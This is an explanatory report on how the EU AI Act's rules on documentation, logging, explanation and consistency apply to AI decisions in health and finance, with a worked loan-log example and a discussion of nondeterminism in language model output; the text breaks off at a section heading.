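# Tracing, explaining and reproducing AI decisions in health and finance under the EU AI Act

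## How the Act assigns duties, and when they apply

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Different parts take effect on different dates. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure when people deal with chatbots or AI-made content, and places few requirements on most other software.

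The Act affects hospitals, lenders and insurers mainly through its high-risk rules, which include duties to document a system, record what it does in operation and make its output understandable to the people who work with it. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives a reason for such rules: people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a particular decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the person affected was treated fairly.

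The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Roles, systems and models

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital, bank or insurer. The Act uses the term "affected person" without defining it; in health and finance, this is the patient, borrower or policyholder whom a decision is about.

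The provider has most of the duties. It must build in logging, write the technical documentation and instructions for use, and take the system through a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and retain the logs they control. Affected people have a few rights and no duties. An organisation can be both provider and deployer, as a bank is when it builds a scoring system for its own lending. Under Article 25, a hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system it has bought if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it.

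The high-risk duties apply to whole AI systems rather than to models alone. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the working product built around it, including the interface, data feeds, thresholds and rules that turn the model's output into a recommendation. A company that builds a loan-assessment tool on another company's language model is therefore responsible for the whole tool, including the model, which it may be unable to inspect. The Act has a separate chapter for large language models and other general-purpose models, whose duties fall on the model's provider and have applied since 2 August 2025.

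### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 makes a system high-risk either through the product it belongs to or through the use it serves.

The product route applies when an AI system meets two conditions. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. The product must also need a conformity assessment by a third party. For medical devices, that third party is a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to carry out such assessments.

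The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that serves only user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or similar non-safety purposes no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that particular duties in the Act can stop applying. These could include the duties on documentation, logging, transparency and human oversight. Makers of medical devices may therefore learn exactly which of these duties they will have only a year before their start date.

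The other route to the high-risk label is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, which applies whether or not the software is part of a regulated product. A provider can avoid the label under Article 6(3) by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption is not available for systems that profile people. A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

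| System | Route | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, where the device needs a notified body | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Triage of patients in emergency care and sorting of emergency calls | Annex III, point 5(d) | 2 December 2027 |
| Eligibility for public healthcare services and benefits | Annex III, point 5(a) | 2 December 2027 |
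| Creditworthiness and credit scores of individuals | Annex III, point 5(b) | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Annex III, point 5(c) | 2 December 2027 |

The routes differ in who checks compliance. On the product route, a notified body may examine the AI requirements along with the rest of the device. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor, as the recitals of the Omnibus confirm. The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, and the Act does not require anyone outside the company to read the technical documentation before the system goes live.

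The Commission's interpretation of these categories is still in draft. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 but missed the deadline. On 19 May 2026 it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with separate parts on general principles, Annex I and Annex III. Arendt's *AI Act*, a law firm's calendar, lists 23 July as the closing date for the consultation. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, the Commission has promised a final text by the end of 2026, but none had appeared by early December.

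The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a later deadline for the classification guidelines, 1 August 2027, but the Omnibus sets that date for separate guidance on how the Act fits together with product-safety law.

The general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so even a final version will not settle disputes. The guidelines will probably still matter a good deal in practice. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, will use them as a benchmark.

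### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

If a bank refuses a loan after an AI system has scored the application, people who ask for "transparency" may want any of four things, each of which the Act treats differently.

Traceability means being able to establish afterwards which system, version, input and person produced a decision. Article 12 provides for this by requiring high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 cover keeping the logs, and the technical documentation under Article 11 describes the system that a log entry refers to.

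Reproducibility is the ability to run the same application again and get the same score. The Act does not expressly require it. The nearest provision is Article 15, which requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. This requirement concerns performance across many cases, so a system could be equally accurate in January and June and still score the same application differently.

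Articles 13 and 14 cover explanation to staff. The provider must make the system transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Neither article expressly requires a reason for each output.

Article 86 requires the deployer, such as a bank, to explain certain kinds of adverse decision to the affected person on request. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to Annex III uses, so a patient whose diagnosis relied on an AI medical device that is high-risk solely through Annex I has no equivalent right under the Act.

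A bank can have one of these abilities without the others. Its log may record which model version scored the application and which loan officer confirmed the result, while the officer does not know why the score was low. Or the officer may understand the score, but the bank may be unable to regenerate it because the supplier has since replaced the model.

Article 50 sets separate duties, which are also called transparency duties. It requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and requires labels on deepfakes and certain other AI-made content. It applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that the Omnibus left most of Article 50 on schedule, and that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to add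 machine-readable marks to their output. Telling a customer under Article 50 that an insurer's chat assistant is a machine does not explain how the insurer set the premium.

### Why the dates moved

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that provisions elsewhere in the Act kept their dates. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its start date must be determined separately.

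The European Parliament and Council gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law. They said that technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They were right about the authorities. Member States had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025, but a year later, by the Future of Privacy Forum's count, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified a definitive single point of contact. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were awaiting final national decisions.

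Businesses also pushed for a two-year pause. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the campaign's supporters included more than 110 companies based in the EU, and attributes the speed of the Omnibus partly to the Commission's lateness with the guidelines.

The Commission originally proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament and Council both rejected this and wrote fixed new dates into the law. Companies can plan around these dates, but they have no assurance that the standards will exist first.

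### What a harmonised standard does

The Act's requirements are broad, and a phrase such as "sufficiently transparent" gives an engineer little detail to work from. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply that detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to show for itself that the method is good enough.

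European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the delays to the standards for high-risk systems. The Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and its extension to August 2025. The first standard, on quality management systems for providers, came out in October 2026. The rest, including those on logging, transparency and human oversight, were still in development about a year before the Annex III date. The Commission can issue "common specifications" instead, but there is no timetable for them.

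### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system reached the market or went into service before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers its operators only once the design changes significantly after that date. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, which could matter to state-run health services.

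The final Omnibus text ties the cut-off to the start of the high-risk rules. The online commentary *Article 111* gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Older commentary is out of date because the original text had a fixed cut-off of 2 August 2026. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published*, for example, warned before the Omnibus was final that systems launched between the old start date and the new one would get no protection.

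The Omnibus also addresses further copies of an old system. EU product law normally goes by the date each individual unit reached the market, but recital 39 of the Omnibus goes by the date of the first unit of the same "type and model". Once one unit is lawfully on the market in time, the provider may go on supplying others without extra obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells an insurance-pricing system to one insurer in November 2027 could therefore sell the identical system to fifty more in 2029. However, the rule appears only in the recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, and Article 111 itself does not mention units or types. The wording also suits scanners better than software that a provider hosts centrally and updates every few weeks.

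Whether a system stays exempt then depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates this in substance with "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, in which case the first part of that test cannot be applied as written. It is unclear whether retraining a credit model each year on fresh data would end the exemption. The rule also gives providers a reason to launch before the cut-off and avoid changing the design afterwards.

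The exemption's wording also takes operators of old systems out of "this Regulation", not just Chapter III. Read literally, it would therefore deny a borrower the Article 86 explanation when the lender uses an exempt system.

### Fines and who imposes them

Article 99 sets ceilings for fines and leaves the detailed penalty rules to the Member States. Banned practices carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Mills, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, 2026). Breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026).

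For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two figures, so a bank with €2 billion in turnover can be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises the limit is the lower figure, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the SME category. A small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover now faces a fine of at most €3 million for such a breach, down from €15 million before the amendment.

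The €15 million penalty tier covers a closed list of articles, which includes providers' duties, deployers' duties under Article 26 and the Article 50 disclosures. The Omnibus added suppliers' duties under Article 25 to share information with the company responsible for a high-risk system. The list does not include Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation. A deployer that refuses an explanation still breaches the Act, but the penalty depends on the rules each Member State sets under its general duty to punish infringements.

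Enforcement in health and finance will be largely national. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, a body within the Commission, exclusive supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same provider or another company in its group. Cuatrecasas notes that the exceptions include systems related to Annex I products and systems used by financial institutions under sectoral rules. Those stay with the national authorities, but governments have yet to appoint several of these authorities.

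## Technical documentation and logs

To trace a refused loan through an AI system, an investigator needs the log, which records what the system did that day, and the technical documentation, which describes the system. The Act regulates the documentation in much more detail than the log and requires it to be kept for at least ten years, compared with at least six months for the log.

### What the file must contain

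*Article 11*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires providers to draw up technical documentation before a high-risk system reaches the market or goes into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements, in enough detail for authorities and notified bodies to check. For a medical device, a single file covers both the Act and device law.

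The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation in nine points. To document the design, the provider must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its different parameters. For example, the file for a credit-scoring system might state that the model estimates the chance of default within a year and that repayment history generally counts for more than income. The provider must also record any trade-offs it made to comply with the Act, such as accepting a slightly less accurate model because staff could interpret it more easily.

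The technical documentation must include, where relevant, datasheets that describe where the training data came from, how the provider selected it, and how it was labelled and cleaned. It does not have to include the data itself. A provider that started from someone else's pre-trained model must explain how it used, integrated or modified that model, which is harder when the model is closed.

The testing part of the documentation covers the procedures and data used, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. The responsible people must date and sign the test reports, so an investigator can see who vouched for a particular version. The provider must also assess what human oversight the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its output.

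Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must identify the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, and describe any changes the provider planned in advance and relevant changes made later. An investigator can use this information to match a log entry to the version of the system that produced it. However, Annex IV does not require the provider to keep each old version in working order, so an investigator may not be able to rerun a case on the version originally used.

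The list applies "as applicable to the relevant AI system", and some items are needed only "where relevant", so two providers' files could differ greatly in depth. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a fast-moving industry where developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and it lists incomplete documentation and weak logging among the main obstacles to audits. The Act will at least make the file compulsory for high-risk systems.

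Smaller companies may supply the same elements on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create and notified bodies have to accept. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended this option to small mid-caps. They also removed the Commission's duty to impose a binding template for the plan for monitoring the system after sale, which is part of the file. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start to apply.

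### Who can demand the file, the data and the code

Article 21 of the AI Act requires a provider to give any competent authority that makes a reasoned request all the information it needs to verify compliance (reproduced in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The authority can also ask for logs under the provider's control. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an EU representative, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation available for ten years.

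The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. For a bank's lending systems, this authority will normally be the financial supervisor. Access can be remote, for instance through a programming interface.

An authority can access a system's source code only as a last resort. It must make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system complies, and have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

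Neither rule mentions a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The omission is odd because a neural network's behaviour depends largely on its weights, while its source code shows how developers trained and ran it. An authority could argue that Article 21 covers weights as information necessary to demonstrate conformity, but a provider might well contest that.

Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation if they need it for their work. Under the Omnibus, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer where necessary. Deployers receive the instructions for use, not the full technical documentation. None of these provisions gives borrowers or patients access to the technical documentation or the logs.

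Article 18 sets the ten-year retention period. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* shows that the period covers the technical documentation, the quality-management records, the EU declaration of conformity and any documents concerning a notified body's decisions or approved changes. Providers that are financial institutions keep the technical documentation with the records they keep under financial law, according to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.18*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service.

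Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years from the date the system reached the market or went into service, not from the date of a decision. If a provider launches a mortgage-scoring system in January 2028 and a bank uses it to refuse an applicant in late 2037, the duty to keep the documentation could end a few weeks later. Article 18 does not list training data among the records to be kept. Article 74 gives authorities a right to see this data, but if an authority asks in the sixth year, the provider may already have deleted it.

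### What Article 12 requires systems to log

The European Commission's *Article 12* is much shorter than Annex IV. Its basic demand for automatic recording is a design requirement for the provider, and a deployer's handwritten notes cannot satisfy it. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
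- helping the provider monitor the system after sale, as Article 72 requires
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use, as Article 26(5) requires

For a credit-scoring system, the first purpose would mean recording when a retrained model replaced the old one. The second would mean keeping past scores so that the provider can compare them with the defaults that followed. The third would mean logging enough detail for a bank to notice a sudden rise in refusals, since a bank that has reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority.

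These purposes all concern supervising a system across many cases, and Article 12 does not mention reconstructing the decision about one person. But the article also requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", so if a system is meant to score individuals, its logs should make individual scores traceable. A provider of such a system would find it hard to defend logging only daily totals.

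Article 12(3) sets detailed minimum contents for logs, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, insurance pricing or emergency triage.

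The biometric list is a minimum for one use, and every other provider must still work out which events its own system has to record to serve the three purposes. A bank's lawyer could argue that a credit log need not name the reviewer because the legislators required a name only for biometric systems, but that difference gives the argument only limited support.

### How long companies keep the logs

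Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law provides otherwise (full text published by the law firm activeMind.legal). Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same rule for deployers. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial law requires.

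Both duties depend on who controls the log. A hospital that runs a triage system on its own servers will usually hold the log. If the provider hosts the system, the provider may hold the full log and the hospital may have only the results on its screen. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that systems routinely outlast their hosting contracts, so a deployer that relies entirely on its supplier's logs takes a risk. The contract should at least specify who exports the logs when it ends.

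Six months is a short time to keep logs for many of these decisions. A borrower who challenges a refusal after eight months might find that the record of the application is gone, even though the technical file still exists. Neither article says that a lender should keep its logs for as long as people can realistically dispute its decisions, but there is a good argument for it, since the period must suit the system's purpose.

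Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider's instructions for use must also describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A bank can make little use of an entry such as "status 4, model B" without a key to the codes.

### A log record for one loan application

Suppose a bank uses a scoring system bought from a vendor, and a loan officer confirms each refusal. The table shows a possible record for one applicant. "Required" means the Act explicitly requires the field, "inferred" means a careful reader would derive it from the three purposes, and "left out" means the Act does not require it in a credit log.

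| Field | Example entry | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Application scored | Required | Article 12 demands an automatic record of relevant events, and scoring is what the system is for |
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 | Inferred | Monitoring depends on the order of events, but the Act names times only for biometric systems |
| System version | 3.2.1 | Inferred | Shows whether the system has changed, and leads to the right technical documentation |
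| Input reference | Application 48213, data as of 10:41 | Inferred | Lets the bank check whether bad data caused a bad score |
| Output | 8.4% estimated risk of default | Inferred | The provider needs past scores to compare with later defaults |
| Threshold | Refuse above 6% | Left out | The bank may set it outside the provider's system |
| Reviewer | Loan officer 217 | Left out | The Act demands a name only for biometric systems |
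| Override | None, refusal confirmed at 11:15 | Inferred | Helps the bank monitor the system, though the officer may record it in other software |

The Act strictly requires only the event to be logged, and even that entry takes a little interpretation. Engineers mostly accept the inferred fields. For example, the appliedAI Institute recommends in its practical guide to the Act that companies log inputs, outputs, timestamps and changes made by users.

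The threshold is the most serious omission. An investigator cannot tell from a score of 8.4% alone whether the bank refused the loan. If the bank had lowered its limit from 10% to 6% in February, an applicant with that score would have passed in January but not after the change. An investigator who knew only the score and the model version might look for a fault in the model when the cause of the refusal was a change in the bank's lending policy.

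With all eight fields, the decision is easy to trace. The application number leads to the log entry, and the version number leads to the technical documentation with its signed test reports. The input reference leads to the data the system used, and the staff number leads to a person who can answer questions.

### Why a complete log may not explain the decision

The record shows that the bank refused the application because 8.4% is above 6%, but not why the system arrived at 8.4%. One applicant might have received that score because of missed card payments and another because of a very recent job change, yet their records could be identical except for the reference numbers. The investigator can retrieve both applicants' data and see that they differ, but still not know which details raised the score.

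The technical documentation describes the relevance of the parameters for the system as a whole, so it does not show which of them decided a particular case. A parameter that matters little across all applicants may have been decisive for one of them. A provider could log an estimate of how much each input contributed to each score, but Article 12 does not require this, and such estimates are not always reliable.

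Verma and colleagues similarly distinguish auditability from explainability. An auditor can use documentation, traceable data and logs to check a system against a standard even if nobody can explain its individual outputs.

The log may also record little about the human part of the decision. It shows that Officer 217 confirmed the refusal 33 minutes after the score appeared, but not whether the officer spent that time studying the application or confirmed the refusal without reviewing it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging work shared by people and AI, argues that many consequential failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which ordinary system logs do not capture. It concludes that such logs are insufficient for compliance in high-risk work and proposes also keeping a minimum record of the interaction.

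The practical point is sound, but the legal conclusion goes further than the wording of Article 12, which concerns the traceability of the system's functioning. Recording how long staff look at each screen would also put them under surveillance.

### Detailed logs and data protection

Logs that help trace a decision can also put privacy at risk. To show exactly what a triage system used, a hospital might copy a patient's symptoms, medication and test results into the log. A lender might copy income, debts and missed payments. Each copy is another place from which sensitive data can leak, and it may be accessible to engineers who would not normally open a patient's record.

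The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary, and it gives health data extra protection. The AI Act does not override these rules, and the Omnibus restates that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act.

A company can argue that the GDPR's data minimisation principle does not prevent it from logging data that the AI Act obliges it to record. This argument covers only data that Article 12 requires. A provider of biometric identification can point to the list in Article 12(3), but a lender has no such list and must justify each field by the three purposes in Article 12(2). Because those purposes are vague, they give providers more freedom to choose what to log under the AI Act but make those choices harder to justify under the GDPR.

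A more practical response is to log a reference to the data instead of a copy. In the loan example, the income and debts stay in the loan file, under its existing access controls, and the log holds only a number that identifies the file. This reduces duplication, but the log still contains personal data as long as the bank can link the number to a customer.

If a nurse corrects a patient's blood pressure an hour after triage, a log that only references the patient's record will lead to the corrected value instead of the one the system used. The hospital can detect such changes by storing a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the original data that will no longer match if the data changes. The fingerprint cannot restore the old value. To recover it, the hospital must keep earlier versions of the record or a protected snapshot.

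Companies can also set different retention periods for different data, for example by deleting copied inputs fairly soon and keeping times, versions and scores for longer. Articles 19 and 26 allow data protection law to change the six-month minimum, but they do not specify when it should. Deleting too much can also harm the people data protection is meant to help, since a patient who suspects a triage error needs the evidence as much as the hospital does.

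The appliedAI Institute advises companies to define who may access the logs and under what conditions, which is sensible whichever approach they take. Deployers can settle these questions when they carry out a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's risk analysis for sensitive processing, because Article 26(9) requires them to use the provider's instructions in it.

### Missing standards and proposals for testing

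Harmonised standards could specify which fields a log needs and how to protect them, but the standards on logging, transparency and human oversight are still in development.

The delay also makes the technical file longer. Without harmonised standards to apply and list in the file, a provider must describe in detail how it met each requirement. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act with product law, including the law on medical devices. These are supposed to build on the unfinished AI Act standards.

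Researchers have started to propose checks without waiting for the standards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) groups the Act's requirements under eleven headings, including technical documentation and record keeping, and breaks each into smaller requirements with methods for checking them. It distinguishes controls, which examine procedures and documents, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. For example, a control checks that a company records the system's actions in tamper-evident logs, while a test checks whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

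In a tamper-evident log, each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, so that changes to old entries can be detected. Buscemi and colleagues take this protection from an auditing manual, and Article 12 does not mention it. They illustrate their scheme with a car-industry system and present the scheme as a reference, not as a complete or binding interpretation of the Act.

The audit-trail check would establish that a log exists and that nobody has secretly edited it, but the log could still omit information needed to trace a decision, such as the threshold. A simple additional test would be to pick fifty refused applications from the previous year and ask someone outside the project to find the system version, input data, threshold and reviewer for each.

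## Reproducing a decision

An investigator who has the system version, input data and threshold behind a refused loan can run the application again. A conventional credit-scoring model will normally return the same score, but a language model may not, even if the model, application and settings are unchanged.

### What the Act requires

The Act contains no express duty to reproduce an individual decision. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires consistent performance, but across many cases taken together. A triage system that gets 95 of every 100 patients right in each test run meets that requirement, even if it gets a different five wrong each time. The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the expected level of performance to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so authorities have some room to expect repeatable output where instability would be dangerous.

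Article 15(4) is a better basis for arguing that decisions must be repeatable. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" arising within them or in their environment. A borrower's lawyer could argue that a score that varies with how busy the server is shows such an inconsistency. The provider could reply that the paragraph's examples, backup and fail-safe plans, concern breakdowns rather than small variations. No court can have settled this yet, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

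The signed test reports under Annex IV let an authority repeat the provider's tests and compare the overall results, but two runs can reach the same accuracy while giving different answers in individual cases. Article 12 logs can identify the version and input behind a decision, but nobody can rerun the decision unless someone has kept that version in working order.

A provider can hardly show that a system performs consistently without running some cases more than once, so repeat-run testing is a reasonable inference from Article 15. Buscemi and colleagues do not list it among their checks for that article, which include stress tests, drift detection, adversarial testing and calibration. Verma and colleagues, citing earlier work, count reproducibility among the properties that make a system easier to audit.

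### Replay, reasons and retraining

Replaying a case means running the original system on the original input and comparing the new output with the original one. Reconstructing the reasons means finding which facts produced the output. Retraining means rebuilding the same model from its data.

A perfect replay of the refused loan would return 8.4% again without explaining why, but it would give the investigator a working copy of the old system to experiment on. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) experimented in this way on a credit model that had denied an applicant. Han changed one factor at a time in three tests, and each change turned the denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons.

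Retraining a model checks the developer's account of how it was built, which matters more to an authority than to a borrower. Repeating a training run exactly is possible but takes careful setup. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, the group behind a widely used program for running language models, reports two identical training runs of an eight-billion-parameter model after the group's engineers fixed a series of low-level settings. A company that has kept the finished model does not need to retrain it to replay a case.

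### What a replay needs

| Item | What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact trained model | A retrained model scores the case differently |
| Input | The data as the system received it | Somebody has since corrected the record |
| Preprocessing | The code that cleans and converts the data | A missing income becomes zero instead of an average |
| Prompt | The full text, including standing instructions | New wording leads to a new answer |
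| Retrieved documents | The passages and their order | The lending policy has changed since |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit | The model picks different words |
| Software | Versions of the serving program and its libraries | A new version does the arithmetic in another order |
| Hardware | Processor type, number and division of work | Another processor rounds differently |

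The last two rows are easy to overlook. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making language models repeatable. The method guarantees identical output only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work across processors all stay the same. For systems in which several AI agents work together, Han would also keep the replies from external tools, the messages between agents and the decision thresholds.

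The company may be unable to control some of these items. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of software that removes patients' identities from clinical notes, used models through an Amazon service that had no random seed setting. One of the models also did not accept the temperature setting.

### A fixed scoring model

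Many credit scores come from a formula with fixed weights, such as a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Han trained two versions of such a model on real home-equity credit applications. The second used more data but the same code, variables and thresholds. Once frozen, each version gave the same score every time it was run, ten times in all.

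The update changed the decisions on 23 of 1,937 applications that neither version was trained on, although the two versions were almost equally good at ranking applicants by risk. All 23 had scores close to a threshold before the update. One applicant's score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just below the 0.55 threshold for denial, so the new version would have referred the case to a person instead of denying it.

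A bank that has only the new version of its model cannot use it to reproduce or explain a denial made by the old version. The bank therefore needs to keep the old version, which takes up very little space if it is a logistic regression. Keeping the old version is just as necessary for a language model, but it may not be enough to reproduce the decision.

### Why a language model can vary at temperature zero

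A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt can produce different text, because the scores can shift slightly between runs.

The shift comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it first adds the two 4s and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

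*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced the variation in language models mainly to changes in batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number depends on traffic. To keep the processor busy, the software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. A loan application can therefore get slightly different token scores at noon and at midnight, depending on how many other requests are processed with it. Many engineers had blamed processor cores finishing their parallel work in an unpredictable order, but the paper showed that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models, since the same calculation on the same data gives identical results every time.

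Rounding differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then depends on that token.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

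### What repeatable output costs

The first version of the fix slowed a job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some optimisation. Later that month, LMSYS cut the average slowdown to about 34% and added a seed for each request, which makes output repeatable even above temperature zero.

Repeatable output for one user could also slow down other users' requests. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. Zhao and colleagues avoided much of the loss by padding batches to a fixed size, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% compared with batch-invariant software. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into two popular serving programs.

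Speed is therefore a much weaker excuse for not making decisions reproducible than it was in 2025, at least for a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. A company that uses a closed model is limited to what its supplier offers.

### How many decisions would change

Suppose a system approves a particular application with probability p each time it runs. The probability that one run approves it and the next refuses is p(1−p), and the reverse order is equally likely, so two runs disagree with probability 2p(1−p). This is 18% at p = 0.9, peaks at 50% when p = 0.5, and falls to about 2% at p = 0.99.

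If 500 of 10,000 applications are borderline with p = 0.9 and the rest always get the same decision, a second run would change about 90 decisions. About 45 people would go from approval to refusal and about 45 the other way, so the approval rate would hardly move and a bank that monitors only totals would not notice the changes.

The figures look worse when only the people refused are counted. The first run refuses about 50 of the 500, and a second run would approve about 45 of those 50.

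Studies that run each case more than twice often report the share of cases whose result changed at least once, which is higher than the share on which any two runs disagree. At p = 0.9, any two runs disagree 18% of the time, but a set of five runs contains at least one disagreement about 41% of the time.

### What repeat-run experiments have found

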